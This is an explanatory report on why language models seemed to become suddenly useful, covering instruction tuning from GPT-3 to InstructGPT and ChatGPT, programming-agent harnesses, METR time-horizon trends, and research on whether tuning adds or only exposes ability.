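# Sudden jumps in the usefulness of language models: instruction tuning, programming agents and what they mean for forecasts

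## What does it mean for a language model to become suddenly useful?

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece, each time picking something likely to follow the text so far. Twice in a few years, they seemed to turn abruptly from a curiosity into a working tool. The first time was in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it, and people had to word their prompts very carefully to get work out of it. InstructGPT, which was GPT-3 with some further training, answered the request. The second time was in late 2025 and 2026, with programming agents built on language models. These agents could already write and run code, but users had to correct them constantly. Then, within months, many users found that they could hand over a job and let the agent work on it alone.

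Both changes felt sudden to users, but the models themselves may not have changed suddenly. What a model can do, how useful it is to someone with work to finish, and how many people use it are different quantities, and they can increase at different rates.

### From base model to assistant

Researchers call a model that has had only its first, main round of training a *base model*. That training is a single exercise, repeated over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model receives a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then nudges the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. In mathematical terms, the training minimises the average of

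−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Grammar, facts and coding conventions all help to predict text, so a large model learns a good deal of each. But nothing in the formula refers to a person who wants something done, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gave this as the reason GPT-3 was awkward to use. OpenAI's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. On a page of school exercises, another exercise is a good guess. Given the same request, InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

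*Instruction tuning*, the further training that made the difference, continues the training of a base model on instructions paired with good responses. Developers often follow it with training on human preferences. OpenAI hired workers to write good answers to prompts from customers, then trained GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the workers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

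### How a programming agent works

A *programming agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports the task done. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness* (many papers say "scaffold"), turns that text into action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

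In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, a programmer types "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the programmer's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the error messages to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The model then outputs a request to open a file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt. Next, the model outputs an edit, which the harness writes to disk, and then a request to run the tests again. If they still fail, the harness adds the new errors to the prompt and the loop repeats.

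The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's equivalent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A single job can take hundreds of tool requests. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness also has to shorten the record of what has happened so far, and details can get lost.

How closely a person supervises a programming agent depends partly on its settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before each file edit and command. In automatic mode, a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in automatic mode.

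### Four curves

*Capability* here means what a model can do on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. *Usefulness* means what a person gains by using the model for real work, after the cost of prompting, checking and repairing. With those two words in hand, four graphs come apart that people often run together:

- capability against computing power, which researchers plot when they train a series of larger and larger models;
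- capability against time, which also depends on how fast companies buy computers and improve their methods;
- usefulness against capability, which depends on the job at least as much as on the model;
- number of users against time.

The same distinction applies to older machines. AI Impacts is a research group that collected cases of abrupt technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several things one could measure about the cotton gin, including how much cotton it could clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, how much real workers cleaned per day, and how many gins were in use. A new gin might change one of these greatly and barely affect another.

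A hypothetical example shows how usefulness can jump while capability rises steadily. Suppose a new model comes out every six months, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, and the share of one-hour programming jobs done correctly rises by ten percentage points each time. Prompting the model and checking its work take ten minutes, so a correct job saves the programmer 50 minutes. If the job is wrong, the programmer takes another 40 minutes to untangle it and then does the whole hour's work by hand, for a net loss of 50 minutes. If p is the share of jobs done correctly, the average saving in minutes is 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50.

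| Month | Training compute (first model = 1) | Jobs done right | Minutes saved per job, if one uses the model | Minutes saved by someone who uses it only when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | −20 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 40% | −10 | 0 |
| 12 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 10,000 | 70% | 20 | 20 |

Capability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute and every six months. The last column stays at zero for a year and then rises sharply. It starts to rise at the *usefulness threshold*, the level of capability at which a model becomes worth using for a kind of task. In this example, the threshold is 50%.

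In the last column, savings begin at the threshold and then grow at an even pace. They might jump if the programmer stopped checking every line once enough jobs came out right, because the ten minutes would then shrink too. The threshold also differs between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. If thresholds were spread evenly across all kinds of work, a steady rise in capability would cross them one at a time, and total usefulness would rise steadily too. A jump that many people notice at once requires many thresholds close together, or some other cause.

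The number of users can lag behind a model's usefulness. A programmer who gave up on the model in month 6 may not look at it again until month 24, when a colleague mentions it. Heavy use also doesn't prove a large gain. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a METR study in which software developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

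### Time horizon

Plotting capability against time over many years is harder than it sounds, because models outgrow each set of test questions and the scores on the next set are not comparable. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, offered a common scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers then had AI agents attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

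p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task when t equals h, so h is called its 50% *time horizon*. The horizon of the best models grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

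A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Combining many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon, because a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. METR always tests a model inside a harness, so the horizon describes the model and harness together.

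A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with every shorter task. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. The human times come from people new to the project, who are much slower than those who know the code. Horizons can also be very different outside software. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

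### How large is a jump?

A *jump*, as the word is used from here on, is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that interval. The natural unit is time. AI Impacts gives a worked example: a quantity stands at 600 units, has been growing by two units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units are a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows by doubling, one counts doublings instead:

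jump = (number of doublings × old doubling time) − time elapsed

If progress stalls and then catches up all at once, subtracting the elapsed time keeps the catch-up from counting as a jump, however dramatic it looks.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) labelled only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. That threshold excludes some famous events, including the drop in error rate from AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard approach to recognising images. The data on language-model time horizons cover less than ten years, so it makes sense to measure jumps in them in months of progress.

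An example from early 2026 shows how much this calculation depends on the trend chosen. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, one of about twelve, an increase of 1.26 doublings. Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) had just estimated the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Opus 4.6 arrived five to six months early on the trend since 2019, about three months early on the 2023 trend and little more than one month early on the 2024 trend. The measurement is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the lower bound the model would have been behind schedule on all three trends.

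This weakness is general. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the trend's slope is more reliable than any one model's horizon. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

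A gain that runs ahead of trend can be a one-off step, after which progress resumes at its old pace from a higher level, or the start of a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts has collected examples of both. Nuclear weapons increased explosive energy per weight by as much as about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate would have. With the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Some inventions do both, such as a superconductor discovered in 1987. It raised the highest working temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and the yearly rate of progress went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

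When a result first departs from the trend, nobody can tell whether it is a step (a one-time jump) or a change of slope (a lasting change in the rate of progress). AI Impacts' rule of thumb was to keep the old trend after one surprising point and start a new one after two in a row. METR's shrinking doubling times look more like a change of slope than a step. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year so far, compared with 185 in 2024, and reported no very large jump in that period.

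The steep middle of an S-curve can look like a sudden jump. Success on any fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100%, so it rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. We can estimate the steepness with the formula of Kwa and colleagues. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, success on one-hour tasks climbs from 14% when the 50% horizon is seven and a half minutes to 50% when it is one hour and 86% when it is eight hours. This rise is fast but not overnight, since it takes six doublings, or about three and a half years at the long-run pace and a year and a half at the pace since 2024. The change may be sharper for a single kind of task. Among tasks of roughly two hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so a user whose work falls in one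 group may see the agent go from useless to reliable between two releases.

The explanations for the two cases are these:

- Model threshold: past a certain scale, models gain an ability that smaller ones lack.
- Compounding reliability: a slightly better chance of getting each step right multiplies over a long task.
- Scoring: marks that give no credit for partial success make steady improvement look like a leap.
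- Tooling: better harnesses put to use ability that the models already had.
- Adoption: many people tried the models, or came back to them, at about the same time.

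## What changed when models were trained to follow instructions?

GPT-3 and the largest version of InstructGPT have the same architecture, and each has 175 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They differ only in the extra training that InstructGPT received, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment.

Without that training, GPT-3 needed a surprising amount of help from its prompts. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, gave it standard language tests, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable, in prompts that ended with the word "Answer". GPT-3 did well on many of them. When the researchers deleted that word, the share of usable answers fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried.

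### How OpenAI made InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's three training steps in detail. In the first, OpenAI trained the model further on contractors' written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model was still learning to predict the next token, but the text it had to predict was now a helpful reply.

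In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this gathers data quickly. The reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network, outputs a single score r for any answer. Its training on these comparisons minimises the average of

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ is the logistic function again. If two answers differ by one point, the reward model is in effect predicting that a person would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With a difference of two points, the prediction is 88%. The finished reward model picked the preferred answer in 72% of comparisons by the contractors it had learned from, and in 70% of those by contractors it had not. That sounds poor until one learns that the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

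The third step is reinforcement learning, which needs no further human answers. The language model writes a reply to one of 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In simplified form, the training maximises the average of

r(reply) − β · log(p_new(reply) / p_step 1(reply)) + γ · log p_new(ordinary text)

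The β term penalises the model for moving far from the version from step one. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained hard enough to raise the score can end up writing text that scores well but nobody would want. The γ term mixes in some of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at several older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The γ term recovered much of the lost performance, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some of those tests.

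All this took far less computation than the original training. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, step one took 4.9 and step three took 60, or about 0.13% and 1.6% of that amount.

### How much better was it?

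OpenAI mainly evaluated its models by asking people which of two outputs they preferred. The raters were about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test on recognising sensitive and harmful text. The same team produced the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their tastes. To check, OpenAI hired a second group who had contributed nothing to the training, and their preferences were about the same.

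Customers had typed the prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI tested the models on prompts from different customers than those whose prompts it had trained on. Nearly half of a large sample of prompts asked for a piece of writing, and another 11% asked for ideas. The customers had been using an early InstructGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that prompts written for a model that follows instructions probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results changed little.

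In 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's outputs to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

GPT-3 did better when OpenAI placed a few examples of requests and good answers ahead of the customer's prompt. The large InstructGPT won against this version 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, down from 85% against GPT-3 without the examples. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time, so the examples alone closed 14 of the 35 points, or two fifths of the gap. The margins of error allow anything from about a fifth to a little over half.

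Finding those examples took skilled work. Two of the researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts, and the attempt with the highest reward model score won. Ordinary customers had no reward model and might not have known that such a trick existed. Tuning the model once reduced the work of prompting for everybody, which made the model more useful. The rest of the gap may reflect new ability, or ability that better prompts could also have drawn out.

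Preference is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because the raters did not have to use the answers. Some other measurements come closer, such as how often a model made up information, which a user would have to find and correct. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 did this 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer.

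InstructGPT also handled some requests unlike those in its training. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, but when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments instead. InstructGPT still made silly mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories.

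### The size threshold, and how it moved

OpenAI's result suggests that even a small model can benefit from tuning. A few months earlier, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had found that tuning made small models worse, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten different wordings for each, and sorted them into twelve kinds of task, such as translation or answering questions about a passage. To test a model on one kind of task, they trained it only on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither received examples.

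The researchers then repeated the experiment with models of five sizes, training them on about 40 tasks. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on unseen kinds of task, but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse.

This looks like the first of the five explanations, an ability that appears only past a certain scale. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggested that a small model may use up all its capacity learning the 40 tasks, which leaves it worse at everything else, while a large one has room to learn the general skill of following instructions. They tested no model between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, so nobody could tell from the experiment whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

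Within weeks, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported gains below the supposed threshold in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned a family of models called T0 in much the same way, and performance on unseen tasks improved at both 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They suggested that the results differed because their instructions were more varied and their models had a different architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before a second part writes the output. These models had also begun their training by filling in gaps in text.

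In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) raised the number of tasks to 1,836. One of the tests they kept out of the training was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Tuning raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 26% to 52%, and of one with 780 million from 25% to 45%. A model with 80 million parameters improved only from 27% to 29%. These models, known as Flan-T5, had the same kind of architecture as T0, but the gains did not depend on it. An 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, which reads and writes strictly from left to right as FLAN does, improved from 24% to 49%. Tuning had made the earlier models of that size worse.

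Later evidence counts against the capacity explanation. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) varied the training mix and found that adding tasks kept improving results on unseen material at every model size except the smallest, 80 million parameters. If a model with 250 million parameters still benefits from more tasks after the first thousand, 40 tasks can hardly have exhausted the capacity of one with 8 billion. There does seem to be a minimum size, but it depends on the training recipe. A forecaster who treated FLAN's graph as a law about size would have been wrong by a factor of at least ten within a year and a half.

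Small models have since improved a great deal. Google's Gemma 3 270M, released in 2025, is smaller than the smallest model in the FLAN experiment, yet it follows simple instructions and is good enough for narrow jobs such as picking names out of a document. In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's board in an email, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that he wanted to create a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. By November 2026, Willison was reporting that Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, could interpret the internal numbers of a neural network while running on a laptop. Small models have improved partly because tuning is better and partly because developers now train them on far more text before tuning starts.

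The choice of training tasks affects usefulness as well as test scores. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the FLAN data and another on the T0 data. Their raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Academic datasets lean towards questions with short answers that a computer can mark, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

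### ChatGPT as a natural experiment

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT on a free web page. Programmers had been able to use similar models for some time through OpenAI's API, which lets software send text to a model and receive a reply. The release therefore resembles a natural experiment in which access changes greatly while capability stays nearly the same. Its value as an experiment depends on how similar the models were. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with the family tree in Ye and colleagues.

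| Model | Base | Further training | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Human demonstrations | API, from January 2021 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, plus model outputs that people gave top marks | API, the default by January 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | The same method | API, during 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning from human rankings | API, late November 2022 |
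| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Dialogues and reinforcement learning | Free web page, 30 November 2022 |

The people who made ChatGPT stressed how little was new. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of the earlier models. If they were right, the earlier models had an *overhang*, meaning ability that users and tools were not yet using.

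Ye and colleagues later tested the models and found much the same. In one test, a model reads a laptop review and judges the writer's opinion of one feature. The three text-davinci models scored 85%, 86% and 84%. The chat model that OpenAI later sold through the API, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored 86%, and it was about level with text-davinci-003 on most of the other tests. However, gpt-3.5-turbo may have differed from the model on the web page in November, and short tests like these do not measure how well a model holds a conversation.

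OpenAI's research paper made reinforcement learning famous, but the InstructGPT models that customers used through most of 2022 had gone through only the simpler kind of tuning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes text-davinci-003 as a true reinforcement-learning model, unlike its predecessor. That model reached the API at almost the same time ChatGPT came out, so the "almost a year" applies to the base model and an earlier style of tuning.

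ChatGPT was also trained on dialogue, which was new. According to OpenAI (2022), people wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this helped because people know roughly how a helpful robot should talk, whereas completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague assignment, both for the model and for the people writing its training data. He said the chat models behaved more sensibly and recognized their own limits better. He thought the instruction-following model released just before ChatGPT would have come "decently close" if OpenAI had given it a chat window, though it would have been less factually accurate.

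No outside programmer had yet built a popular chatbot, and OpenAI's own rules had hindered such projects. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman says that the model had been on the API for around ten months and that OpenAI had kept urging people to build something based on dialogue. But a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, rejected open-ended conversational programs because users might become attached to them or seek medical advice. Futurism reported that in September 2021 OpenAI told the programmer Jason Rohrer to water down a GPT-3 chatbot named Samantha or shut it down.

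OpenAI opened access to its models in stages. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reports that the waiting list ended in November 2021, when OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval on 25 October 2022 and to register their applications on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Because of these restrictions, the lack of a popular chatbot before ChatGPT is weak evidence that earlier models were not good enough for one.

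Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract so many users so quickly. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess in the account quoted by Willison (2023) was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. Gergely, in *Inside OpenAI*, reports more than 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and Willison (2025) gives 800 million by November 2025.

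The first of these numbers is the most informative. The model cannot have improved much in five days, so nearly all of the growth must have come from people discovering something that already worked. Anyone who measured capability by the number of users would have inferred an enormous leap that week, although benchmark scores barely changed. The later numbers reflect several causes, since OpenAI replaced the underlying model more than once.

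These figures can't show when the models became good enough for the general public. That may have happened with the dialogue training in late 2022, or months earlier, when few people outside the software world had a convenient way to try them. The figures also don't separate the effect of the chat window from that of the price. One commenter on the Altman transcript credits the excitement to OpenAI letting anyone use the model for free, and adds that Anthropic had trained an extremely similar conversational agent long before. Anthropic kept it for research, and it attracted almost no attention.

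## Did instruction tuning add ability or expose it?

Turning the largest GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Such a small amount of extra training seems unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. Perhaps GPT-3 already had most of InstructGPT's ability, and tuning only made it easier to use.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the training that produces a base model. Alignment, which here means instruction tuning and training on human preferences, then teaches the model which format to use with people. A base model can write all the kinds of text found on the internet, including exam papers, arguments, adverts and helpful replies, and tuning gets it to stick to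 the helpful replies.

### A thousand examples, a few parameters or a good prompt

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on just 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning model from late 2022, 65% of the time. They judged it at least as good as GPT-4's answer 43% of the time, so GPT-4 was clearly the better model.

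In a side experiment with a smaller model, training on 16 times as many examples of the same kind left the quality of the answers about the same, whereas training on more varied prompts and better-written answers improved it. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the researchers added just 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46.

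Tuning can also work while changing very little of the model. A popular method called LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that even this can be more than necessary. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of grade-school maths problems with LoRA on every layer, and 37.5% with LoRA on only the middle layers. Still, 1% of 7 billion parameters is 70 million numbers, which can hold a good deal of new information.

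The most direct evidence comes from experiments that don't change the model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a 1,011-token prompt that described a helpful assistant and gave three sample questions with friendly, well-organised answers. They put it before each of 1,000 test requests and had OpenAI's models rate the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

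| Base model | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For the smaller Llama model, the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap. OpenAI's best prompt for GPT-3 had closed only about two fifths, though on a different measure.

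Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with its tuned version one token at a time. At each point in the tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked which token it ranked first. The base model's top choice matched the tuned model's token 78% of the time. Many of the differences were in words like "However" and "Thank", which affect the tone of a reply but carry few facts. But this method counts every token equally, even though a single wrong digit can make a sum wrong. The base model also had the advantage of continuing an answer that the tuned model had started.

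### Good style can hide missing ability

Most of this evidence depends on people's impressions of answers, which can mislead. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, the models did no better than before, and sometimes worse. They copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the mistakes.

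This result fits the hypothesis, because tuning failed to add ability that the base models lacked, and switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding data. But it also weakens LIMA's evidence, because LIMA's raters may have been just as easy to impress. And tuning did improve one ability when Gudibande and colleagues trained specifically for it. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests, their models came much closer to ChatGPT's score on that test.

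*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared a copy of Meta's Llama 3 trained on the LIMA examples with another trained on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school maths word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1% of the time.

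They also varied the number of training examples. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling all the way to the full set of 7,500. Across maths, programming and other tasks, the scores roughly followed a power law:

score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. Doubling the number of examples always multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^(1/b). If b were 4, doubling the examples would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. If tuning taught only format, the scores should have levelled off after the first hundred examples.

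### Measuring the missing part in bits

Zhou and Raghavendra could both be right, because nobody had defined what it takes for an ability to be "already there". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed a definition that measures in bits how much is missing. It defines the *complexity* of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it.

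Grade-school maths shows how the definition works. A task T consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring rule. An input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. The rule gives one point for "five" and none for a wrong answer, and a program's score is its average over all the problems. For a target score δ, such as 90%,

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

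The program has to contain everything it needs. To get 90% of the problems right, it would have to cope with ordinary English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose that the program can call on a language model with parameters θ, and that the model doesn't count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ

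If the model is already good at word problems, a short prompt may be enough. If the model doesn't help, the program must contain everything needed for the task, and C(T_δ | θ) is about as large as C(T_δ). The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

No general method can find the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs around a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA add-on, and recorded each one's size and score. They calculated how far the model itself could compress the prompts and examples. A token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so text that the model predicts well needs few bits.

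The researchers used SmolLM3 and Olmo3, two model families with public training data. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without such help. The table shows what some of the programs achieved. For the two smaller models, it gives the best score the researchers found.

| Base model | Size of program | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 32 billion parameters | 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) | 72.2% |
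| Olmo3, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3, 7 billion parameters | 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

For the largest model, half a kilobyte of information, about a short paragraph of plain text, was enough to reach 72%. The next six points took about 275 times as much. So LIMA and the power law can both hold. Decent performance may need very little information beyond the base model, while each further improvement needs more. SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. Storing all of its 3 billion parameters takes about 50 billion bits, so a program of that size could hold a complete replacement for the model. A much shorter program may exist, but the researchers didn't find one that did as well.

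Pretraining put these scores within reach. When the researchers started from random parameters, they couldn't get the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 above 1.1%. Post-training, meaning all the tuning after pretraining, shortened the program needed for a high score. For the finished versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3, a program of about a kilobyte did nearly as well as any longer one. Part of this reduction in length may come from practice, since the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. That looks more like added ability, although the program lengths are only upper limits, and some undiscovered program might have got the same score from the base model.

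The definition turns a yes-or-no dispute into a question of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also leave out the effort of finding the program, which can matter more to a user than its length.

### When a cheap change can cause a jump

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or light training. If a model builds up unused ability during pretraining, elicitation can make a lot of it usable at once.

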